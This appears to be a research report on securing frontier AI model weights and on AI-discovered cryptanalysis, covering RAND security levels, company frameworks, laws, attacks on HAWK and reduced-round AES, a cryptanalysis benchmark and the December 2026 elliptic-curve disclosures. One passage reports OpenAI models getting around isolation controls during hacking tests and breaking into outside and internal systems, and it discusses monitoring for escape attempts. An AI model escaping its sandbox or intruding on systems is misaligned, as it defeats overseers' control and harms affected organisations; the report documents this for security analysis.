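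If a tenth of the file is enough, as RAND cautiously assumes, an attacker would need 18.5 days instead of 185. For the theft of a tenth to take a year, the limit would have to be about 50 kilobits per second, or roughly 1,000 words of text per second. The draft leaves each company to choose a limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Any limit only delays the theft, so someone has to find the intruder before it is complete.

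### Which attackers the companies plan for

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) follows RAND's scale most closely, though it adopts each level's goals and not the specific measures. For models that could cause severe harm by helping with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 for a company approaching that point.

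Google argues that the people a model would help most to build a weapon have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the model. But they could get the weights from a criminal group that stole and sold them, or from a state that leaked them. Google accepts that well-funded states might want the weights of models that are good at hacking. It expects automated defences and adaptation by society to limit the damage, and concludes that the "costs to innovation" of stronger security are probably not justified.

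The levels are also only recommendations. Google can accept weaker security if it judges that adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better.

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, reproduces the list of attackers that ASL-3 should stop: politically motivated hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list leaves out states that develop new attacks for a particular target. In RAND's terms, ASL-3 aims to stop attackers up to roughly OC3. Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level theft later, especially if a model dramatically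 accelerated AI research.

Anthropic has since weakened its commitment to match security to a model's abilities. Under its original policy, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 in February 2026 and cited RAND's finding that SL5 was "currently not possible". The new policy describes some measures that the whole industry should take, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company now publishes its plans for better security in a roadmap. It will grade itself against the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

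OpenAI does not name the attackers it expects to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption in storage and in transit, approval by several people, detailed logs, staff screening and limits on how fast anyone can query the model. Most of these also appear in RAND's security levels, but without a stated attacker, a reader can't tell whether they are meant to stop a lone criminal or a state. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already asked the company to state which attackers it planned to withstand and to keep SL5 possible.

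More recently, OpenAI has faced a threat from its own models. During internal hacking tests in 2026, they got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown faults in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

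OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older and separate safety policy, requires sufficient safeguards for a model at this level during development, even if the company never releases it. OpenAI responded by monitoring Astra for risky actions during training and testing as well as in use. This monitoring addresses escape attempts by the model but not theft of its weights. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to escape as a kind of insider. Much of what stops a spy would also stop such a model, but the first version of the standard has no measures designed specifically for it.

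### Who has checked

The companies mostly assess their own security. Google has people try to break into its systems and uses the results to improve them. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new Security Level 2+ but criticised the framework's "limited external accountability".

OpenAI uses outside assessments and holds ISO 27001 certification, an international standard for managing information security. The certification shows that a company has a security programme and follows it, but not that the programme would stop a criminal group with a million dollars from stealing the weights. The framework includes no results from attempted break-ins.

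Anthropic publishes the most about its own security. Its policy now requires regular Risk Reports, and the first, published in February 2026, has an appendix on weight security. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the August edition disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company could have kept to itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), another commentary, points out that hacking by AI is not among the four threats that the policy formally rates. Yet it prompted more of the changes in the August report than any other subject, and also comes up in the appendix on weight security. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

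An outside review of a report tests security less directly than an outside attack on the system. RAND's levels are claims about what an attacker could do, and the most direct way to check one is to hire people with the matching skills and budget to try. Companies of this size can afford such a test at the OC3 level, but a test at the OC5 level would require a state's budget and methods, so even a company that built everything in the draft could not fully test its defences.

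### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a company that planned only for amateur attackers could comply if it explained this clearly. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights, even by a foreign state, counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

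New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. That is small compared with the cost of the buildings and staff in the SL5 draft.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it must state which attackers their security measures should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also asks for specific protections, such as encrypted storage of weights and independent security reviews. It exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already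 download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them.

OpenAI wrote its framework partly to meet these rules, and describes it as the public summary of a longer document for the EU. The longer document should therefore name the attackers that the summary leaves out, which would let the regulator, but not the public, know what OpenAI is aiming for.

None of these laws requires a particular RAND level. More detailed rules may come from NIST, which released a draft on the security of AI data centres, SP 800-239, in summer 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations.

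### The cost of the top level

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what SL5 would cost. Supporters of SL5 can weigh its cost against the losses from a theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a theft could wipe out years of a country's technological lead. Shielded buildings and trained guards can protect one model after another, which spreads their cost across models. The strictest rules apply only inside the enclave, and most research code can stay outside it.

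The government could also take on part of the work. IFP's proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, co-written by one of RAND's authors, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. The government can provide things that companies can't get with money alone, such as security clearances and encryption devices the NSA has certified for classified information.

The main objection to SL5 is that it would slow research down. Researchers could no longer experiment freely and directly on the weights, and companies might have to give up training one model across several sites. OpenAI's recent experience gives a rough idea of the burden of lesser measures. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form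 of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. So at least one leading company will accept a considerable delay for safety, but it did so after a serious incident and for a limited time, whereas SL5 would be permanent.

A company that accepts such burdens alone may fall behind competitors that do not. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not committing to the strictest measures alone, and Google argues that its recommended levels will do little good unless the whole field adopts them. The argument is strong when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief can pick the least protected one, but it is much weaker for a company with a clear lead. If only one company has a model that can automate AI research, that company's security determines whether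 others can steal it.

SL5 may also come too late. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028 and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. Either could happen before the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, and the draft's main purpose is to protect a company at that stage.

The delay would affect some measures more than others. A company could limit outgoing data, require two people for sensitive commands and screen its staff without waiting for a new generation of chips. Shielded buildings and tamper-resistant accelerators take the longest, and Thiergart and colleagues note that current commercial accelerators still don't resist physical tampering well enough. A company that reached the critical stage in 2027 could therefore make remote theft of the weights very slow,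 but would have much less protection against someone who got into the building.

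## Claude's attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and on weakened AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One weakens HAWK, the candidate signature scheme, and the other speeds up a known attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that usually protects stored weights. Nobody protects real data with HAWK or shortened AES, so neither attack endangers a system in use. The two attacks are the clearest published record of a model doing new cryptanalysis, because Anthropic released both papers, the code and an account of the model's reasoning on AES.

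### A private key hidden in a grid

In 2022 NIST asked for additional signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. Nine candidates reached the third round in May 2026, and HAWK was the only one based on lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026). At the time, NIST said that HAWK needed "a more complete understanding" of its fairly new security assumptions, according to a thread on the agency's mailing list, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

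A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. A set of arrows describes the grid if adding and subtracting them reaches every point, and many sets describe the same grid. HAWK's private key is a set of short arrows for a plain square grid. The public key gives only their lengths and the angles between them.

In two dimensions, the arrows (2, 1) and (3, 2) have squared lengths of 5 and 13. Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives 8, which, together with the lengths, determines the angle between them. Anyone who knew the numbers 5, 13 and 8 could find these arrows, or an equally good pair, by trying small whole numbers. In HAWK, any set of arrows that fits the public key would let an attacker forge signatures. But HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, has 1,024 dimensions,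 so trial and error won't work.

The best earlier attack starts with long vectors and gradually shortens them. Its slowest step is an exact search for the shortest vector in a smaller lattice. By a common rule of thumb, the work this search takes doubles with every three or four added dimensions. HAWK's designers calculated that attacking HAWK-512 would require searching in 452 dimensions.

### The symmetry

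Part of a better attack on HAWK already existed. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice (a way of mapping it onto itself without changing any distances) could halve the scheme's bits of security. They did not have such a symmetry and said HAWK was not affected at the time. Other researchers had used a different symmetry to attack related schemes, but NIST thought those techniques did not seem to apply to the number systems HAWK uses.

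*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes a symmetry Claude found that works against HAWK. HAWK keeps its keys compact by writing them as polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Replacing *x* with −*x* in a polynomial leaves the even powers unchanged and changes the sign of the odd ones. Doing this to the private key gives a flipped key, and a matrix V converts one into the other.

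The attacker knows neither private key, but the public key gives linear equations that V must satisfy. The solutions form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest arrows. Because this lattice is almost a square grid, a known method can find V. For HAWK-512, this requires a search in 257 dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles's method then turns V into a working private key.

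| Version | Search dimension before | Search dimension after | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2<sup>62</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> |

The first row uses a simpler way of counting work than the other two, and Anthropic's post gives 2<sup>64</sup> as the starting point for HAWK-256. Anthropic says that the attack halves the effective key size. The drop from 150 to 108 is smaller than that because 2<sup>108</sup> is a proven upper limit that allows for several million repetitions of the search. Straznickas and Weis's less cautious estimate is about 2<sup>81</sup> for HAWK-512 and 2<sup>147</sup> for HAWK-1024, which is close to half.

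At 10<sup>18</sup> elementary operations a second, 2<sup>108</sup> operations would take about ten million years, but 2<sup>81</sup> would take less than a month. Neither figure includes the time needed to move data in and out of memory, which would slow a real attack considerably. Anthropic still considers the larger versions impractical to attack, and Straznickas and Weis did not try to attack them.

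Claude's attack broke HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme that the designers had published as a challenge. The attack program recovered two private keys, each in a few hours on a single 96-core server. HAWK's own software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and posted it on NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. Within about five hours a cryptographer replied that the result had been independently confirmed, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn. Doubling the key size could have restored its security, but HAWK's main advantage was being smaller and faster than its rivals. The attack does not apply to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, or to lattice cryptography in general.

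### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, encrypts 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table called the S-box, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with part of the key. The last round skips the mixing. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to find out how much security margin the full cipher has. The number of steps an attack needs rises steeply with each added round. According to *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), the best earlier attacks took about 2<sup>16</sup> steps for five rounds, 2<sup>40</sup> for six and 2<sup>100</sup> for seven.

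Claude improved an attack on seven-round AES that Derbez, Fouque and Jean published in 2013 in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. It is a chosen-plaintext attack, which assumes that the attacker can make the key's owner encrypt any text and can see the results. It also uses extra memory to save time, by doing part of the work in advance and storing the answers.

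The precomputation covers the four middle rounds. The attacker takes 256 inputs that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value, and records one byte of each output. There are 2<sup>2048</sup> possible lists of 256 bytes, but a few internal bytes determine which one appears, so four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of them. The attacker stores the relevant lists in a table with about 2<sup>88</sup> entries.

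Next, the attacker collects real encryptions, guesses some key bytes from the outer rounds and uses them to undo those rounds. If the resulting list is in the table, the guess is probably right. The table saves the attacker from redoing the work on the middle rounds for each guess. In the 2013 attack, every promising pair of messages left three unknowns with about 256 possibilities each, or 16.8 million combinations. Claude removed one of the three, which leaves 65,536.

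### Removing the 256-way guess

The attacker searches the table by comparing fingerprints, short values computed from the lists. In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir used a fingerprint to make a different key byte irrelevant. That byte only changes the order of the list, so they counted how often each value occurs and ignored the order.

The byte that Claude removed is harder to deal with because it acts through the S-box. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, explain how the new fingerprint gets around this. The S-box takes the reciprocal of each byte, in a number system with 256 elements, and then scrambles it in a fixed way that anyone can undo. As a result, each value *d* in the stored list corresponds to a value *g* that the attacker can compute from the real encryptions:

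*g* = *s*<sup>2</sup>/*d* + *s*

Here *s* is an unknown byte that is the same for the whole list. Subtracting one *g* from another cancels the added *s* and leaves *s*<sup>2</sup>(1/*d*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*d*<sub>2</sub>). Dividing one such difference by another also cancels *s*<sup>2</sup>. The attacker can compute the resulting ratio from either list without knowing *s*. The two lists are in different orders, so the fingerprint combines all the differences in a way that doesn't depend on order. Claude called this method a Möbius bridge, after the type of formula that links *g* and *d*. A later step recovers the missing key byte.

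The simplest version of this fingerprint takes about 500,000 table lookups to compute, compared with 1,280 for the step it replaces, which would have cancelled out the gain. Claude found shortcuts that cut this to between 388 and 1,690 lookups, depending on how many of the shortcuts are counted. The total work falls from 2<sup>99</sup> to between 2<sup>89.3</sup> and 2<sup>91.4</sup>, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

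Some of the shortcuts would also speed up the old attack. Nasr and Carlini timed the main components of both attacks on the same machine and estimated that the new attack is about 360 times as fast as the 2013 attack as published, but only about 115 times as fast once the old attack has the same shortcuts. The method also can't remove a second byte, because all the other unknown bytes pass through the step that mixes bytes in groups of four, which destroys the simple relation between *g* and *d*.

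Like the old attack, the new one needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen plaintexts. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that collecting them remains the bottleneck, so the overall complexity of this form of the attack has not improved. In a variant that balances data, time and memory, the largest of the three falls from 2<sup>99</sup> to 2<sup>96.3</sup>, a reduction of only about 6.5-fold.

### The distance to an encrypted weight file

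An encrypted weight file gives a thief far less data than this attack requires, and the thief did not choose its contents. The file for Kimi K3 consists of about 10<sup>11</sup> blocks of 16 bytes. The attack requires 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> blocks of text chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the same key, about 400 quintillion times as many. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a commentary, calculates that just transmitting them at one terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years.

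Even with that data, the thief would face a cipher with more rounds. The best attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 is only about four times faster than trying every key. Even if someone found an attack 800 times faster than trying every key, a machine that can test 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second by brute force would need about 13 billion years to carry it out. AES uses 14 rounds with the 256-bit keys that RAND recommends for SL2 and above. Attacks on AES-256 had reached ten rounds by 2016, but they are also far from practical.

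The cryptographer Matthew Green argues on the blog Cryptography Engineering that symmetric ciphers should hold up well against AI, because their designers can combine many operations that are quick to perform and very hard to untangle. AI may also help them design stronger ciphers. Claude's attack exploited an algebraic structure in the S-box that AES's designers had chosen because it provably resists another kind of attack, but the cipher's other operations limited the attack's effect. A thief with an encrypted file of weights would do much better to look for the key, or for a machine that has already decrypted them.

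### Prompting and checking

Each of the two results cost about $100,000 in computing. For HAWK, several copies of Claude with access to mathematical software and published research worked together for about 60 hours, which included developing and verifying the attack. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave organisational advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy of Claude rejected the decisive idea as unworkable, but a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

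Claude needed more persuasion to attack AES. In the first runs it gave up, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try, and Claude then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. The record of its reasoning, which Anthropic (2026) published with the paper, begins with a brief that describes Claude as an "inventor" of new attacks on six-round AES.

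The researcher then suggested attacking seven rounds and sent three more substantive messages, telling Claude not to look for simple attacks or switch to another cipher. Claude found the main idea after three days and finished the attack a few days later, after a billion tokens of output. Claude produced the mathematics, while people chose the target and kept it working on the problem.

RAND assumes an OC3 group could spend well over $100,000, but such a group would also need access to a model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. Neither of Claude's attacks breaks encryption in use, which RAND thought only a few states could do, but the HAWK result shows that such research can cost far less than a state's budget.

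The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack, because anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether it recovers a key. The full AES attack is impractical to run, so two researchers who were not cryptographers spent several hundred hours over nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct. They ran the whole attack on a miniature cipher with 24-bit keys and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES, they supplied the two things that are infeasible to find, the matching table entry and a suitable pair of messages, and recovered 50 keys out of 50. They also had a computer check a proof that wrong guesses rarely produce a matching fingerprint, though the proof assumes wrong guesses behave randomly and covers a longer fingerprint than the attack uses.

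A day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which uses the same reciprocal in the S-box to speed up the same 2013 attack. They had probably been working on it independently. This makes it more likely that Claude's idea is sound, and suggests that human specialists were about to find something similar.

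Green thinks checking results is the new bottleneck, because models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones. Computer-checked proofs help, but an expert still has to confirm that the proved theorem is the intended one. This is mainly a problem for researchers, because a criminal or a spy only needs attacks that work when run, and those are the easiest to check.

### Thirteen rounds of LEA and six of Serpent

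Anthropic then studied other ciphers, and two of the results are practical attacks. One is against LEA, an internationally standardized cipher for devices with little computing power. LEA has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2<sup>98</sup> pairs of texts and 2<sup>86</sup> steps. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2<sup>30</sup> encrypted texts, about 17 gigabytes, and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer.

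Claude found a practical way to recover the key from a six-round version of the Serpent cipher, which normally has 32 rounds. Its attack extends a published one that required more than 2<sup>70</sup> pairs of texts and 2<sup>90</sup> decryptions. Claude also sped up some attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, but by less than a factor of ten.

The gains for LEA and Serpent are much larger than the gain for AES. Both ciphers have received less attention than AES, so there may have been more left to find. The attacks do not reach 11 of LEA's rounds or 26 of Serpent's, so both ciphers keep a wide security margin. The LEA attack is easy to confirm by choosing a random key and recovering it, but when Anthropic announced the results in July, it had not yet worked out exactly how much data the attack needs or why some keys are harder to recover than others.

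### CryptanalysisBench

CryptanalysisBench gives a broader picture of how often models succeed than a few selected successes can. Fluri and colleagues built it at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions. Nasr and Carlini, who wrote the AES paper, also worked on it. The benchmark has 191 tasks, each based on a real cryptographic method, mostly from entries to four NIST competitions.

In each task, the model receives the source code of a cryptographic method and must write a program that breaks the method. A separate machine holds the secret keys and answers only the requests that the rules allow. The program must then succeed again with new keys. If guessing would work half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds.

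Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the methods. Almost none of the other 142 had a known attack fast enough to run, so the benchmark includes each of them at full strength and in three weakened versions. Five models each had two attempts at every task, with up to two hours per attempt.

| Model | Known breaks reproduced, of 49 | Easy versions broken | Medium versions broken | Hard versions broken | Full strength broken |
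|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

The last column counts the methods broken at full strength. Together, the models broke 14, but only two of these, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in the design itself. Of the rest, ten had errors in their code and two had incomplete specifications.

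SpoC, an encryption method for small devices, skips its first scrambling step when the message and the data that goes with it are both empty. An attacker can compare the response to an empty message with the response to a short one to learn the method's entire internal state, then work backwards to the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found this attack, using the same two requests. KINDI is a method for agreeing on keys, and its designers had published a proof that it resists a certain kind of attack. Mythos 5 found that a step in the proof is false and used the mistake to recover the private key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw.

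Models may reproduce published attacks from their training data, especially on the older methods. To test this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. That attack can recover a secret from as few as 11 outputs. Four of six models recovered it with simpler methods when they could request at least 25 outputs. None succeeded with 15 or fewer, and none rediscovered the main idea of the published attack. This suggests that the models can work out an attack themselves but had not matched the best recent human work on this problem.

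The models usually spotted the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working program. With 16 hours per task, Mythos 5 reproduced 47 of the 49 known breaks, including the attack on SIKE, which took it 8.9 hours. Newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced none of the known breaks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 9, and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 30.

The benchmark counts only attacks that run, so it would not count an improvement like the one on seven-round AES. No model broke full AES. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the work. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, which reproduced two thirds of the known breaks, so safeguards on the leading models don't fully prevent attackers from getting this ability.

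### Ordinary progress or an early warning

Green thinks the HAWK attack is much more important than the one on AES. It weakened a scheme that had a real chance of becoming a standard, and it came with code demonstrating the weakness. The AES result modestly improves an attack that still cannot be run in practice, and Green doubts that a real implementation would achieve the full theoretical speed-up. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes the findings as early results but "definitely something to watch".

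Both attacks arguably show cryptography working as it should. NIST holds open contests so that researchers will find weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme, and they have eliminated other candidates in the same way. The work on AES continues a line of research almost 20 years old, and Bao and colleagues reached a similar improvement at about the same time. On this view, AI allows more and faster research within a process already designed to cope with new attacks.

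Anthropic accepts that both results are of an expected kind but also considers them a warning. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and Claude weakened it in 60 hours, directed by someone who did not specialise in lattices. A year earlier, models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Anthropic expects that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that models will soon find. It described these two attacks as its strongest so far, but other developers and intelligence agencies do not have to publish theirs, so a lack of public breaks is only limited reassurance.

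A model that can study a cryptographic method tirelessly for $100,000 is a serious threat if the method has survived because few people looked at it closely. This is true of HAWK, since the attack combined known tools and required no fundamentally new mathematics. AES, however, has survived decades of close study, and a billion tokens of work produced only a small gain against a shortened version. The evidence so far therefore gives little reason to worry about the AES encryption on a weight file.

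The HAWK attack gives more reason to worry about the public-key methods that protect weights in transit and sign the software that handles them. Green points out that these methods need a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, except for someone who holds the secret key. People have found only a few such problems, and too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks.

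## The weaknesses in public-key cryptography disclosed in December 2026

Four months after Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in public-key cryptography in everyday use. Press reports and most outside experts suggest the weaknesses are in elliptic-curve cryptography, which most secure web connections use. As of 8 December 2026, neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected methods or said how much an attack would cost.

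### The events of November and December

Rumours that AI had broken encryption spread for two weeks in November. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that some social media posts falsely claimed RSA had been broken. But Anthropic did have new results to announce. On 16 November it had shown several cryptographers its work on lattices, the grids of points on which HAWK and the main post-quantum standards are based. A newly formed panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the work before publication.

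Anthropic published the results as four papers on 30 November. One describes how a quantum computer could attack the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures. The same day, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. According to int08h's timeline of the week, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), these problems included factoring, which RSA depends on, and discrete logarithms, which elliptic-curve cryptography depends on. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

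On 2 December the NSA (2026) told operators of US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing reports from AI companies of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". A joint statement by the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director was more measured, saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). That night, eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for faster migration.

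Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, soon confirmed the result behind the advisory, telling the Financial Times "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He also saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that their models had made the discoveries.

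### Official statements and press reports

The joint statement contains most of what is officially known. Researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users will have to replace the affected methods, not just correct the code. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact discovery dates.

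More specific claims come from unnamed sources. On 3 December the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had said P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, "was broken". Schneier added that cryptographers use this word differently from other people. They call a method broken if any attack beats its expected strength, even if the attack is impractical.

The New York Times reported on 7 December that the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). "Weaker version" could mean curves with shorter keys, such as P-256, or curves of some special type. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. But in their joint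 statement, the companies say they found the weaknesses separately. Two independent discoveries would suggest that other developers can soon do the same. Replication would be weaker evidence of that, because finding a weakness is easier for a company that knows what to look for.

### Why a 256-bit curve has 128 bits of security

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> + *ax* + *b*. In cryptography, the numbers wrap around at a large prime, like the hours on a clock, so the curve has a finite number of points. A fixed rule, called addition, combines any two points into a third. All users of a curve share a starting point *G*. A private key is a secret number *k*, and the public key *K* is the sum of *k* copies of *G*.

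Computing *K* from *k* is quick because each result can be doubled. To find 13*G*, the owner doubles *G* three times to get 2*G*, 4*G* and 8*G*, then adds 8*G*, 4*G* and *G*. A 256-bit key takes at most about 500 doublings and additions. Finding *k* from *K* is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a comparable shortcut for it.

An attacker can still find *k* faster than by trying every value. Pollard's rho, the best general method, combines multiples of *G* and *K* in different ways until two combinations give the same point. If *aG* + *bK* = *cG* + *dK*, then *k* = (*a* − *c*)/(*d* − *b*), where the arithmetic wraps around at the number of points.

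Such a match becomes likely once the number of tries reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. For example, two people in a group of 23 probably share one of the 365 possible birthdays, because the group contains 253 pairs. P-256 has about 2<sup>256</sup> points, so the attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* lists this figure for P-256, and 2<sup>192</sup> for the 384-bit curve P-384.

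RSA needs longer keys than elliptic-curve cryptography because the best factoring method, the number field sieve, is much faster than a square-root attack. According to Green's blog post *A riddle wrapped in a curve*, an RSA key must be at least 3,072 bits long to match a 256-bit curve. Short keys make elliptic curves convenient but leave little security margin. Green wrote the post after the NSA dropped P-256 from its recommended methods in 2015, and noted that P-256 would be the first curve to fall below 128 bits of security if there were even a modest advance against elliptic curves.

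### Clues in the NSA's advice

The NSA's advisory does not identify the weak methods, but it lists methods that operators should look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list includes all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521, and that it omits RSA. Operators may use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, or 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems, until they can switch to post-quantum signatures.

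Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum attack would be a serious threat only alongside much better quantum computers, and the NSA did not mention any.

According to int08h's summary, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi thinks P-256's absence from the new advice is weak evidence of a new attack, because the NSA stopped recommending P-256 a decade ago.

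Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds a better clue in how the NSA treats older systems. NIST rates P-256 at 128 bits of security and 2,048-bit RSA at only 112, yet the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in these systems and not P-256. One innocent explanation is that the NSA knows of no equipment that supports P-256 but not P-384. But from 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will also stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, while still trusting their 2,048-bit RSA keys.

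That suggests P-256 is now weaker than 2,048-bit RSA, which provides about 112 bits of security. Chrome will continue to accept P-256 keys from individual websites, although it rejects 1,024-bit RSA keys, which provide about 80 bits. Garrett tentatively infers from this that P-256 still provides at least 80 bits. If both inferences are right, P-256 now provides between 80 and 112 bits of security, but both rest on one company's migration plan.

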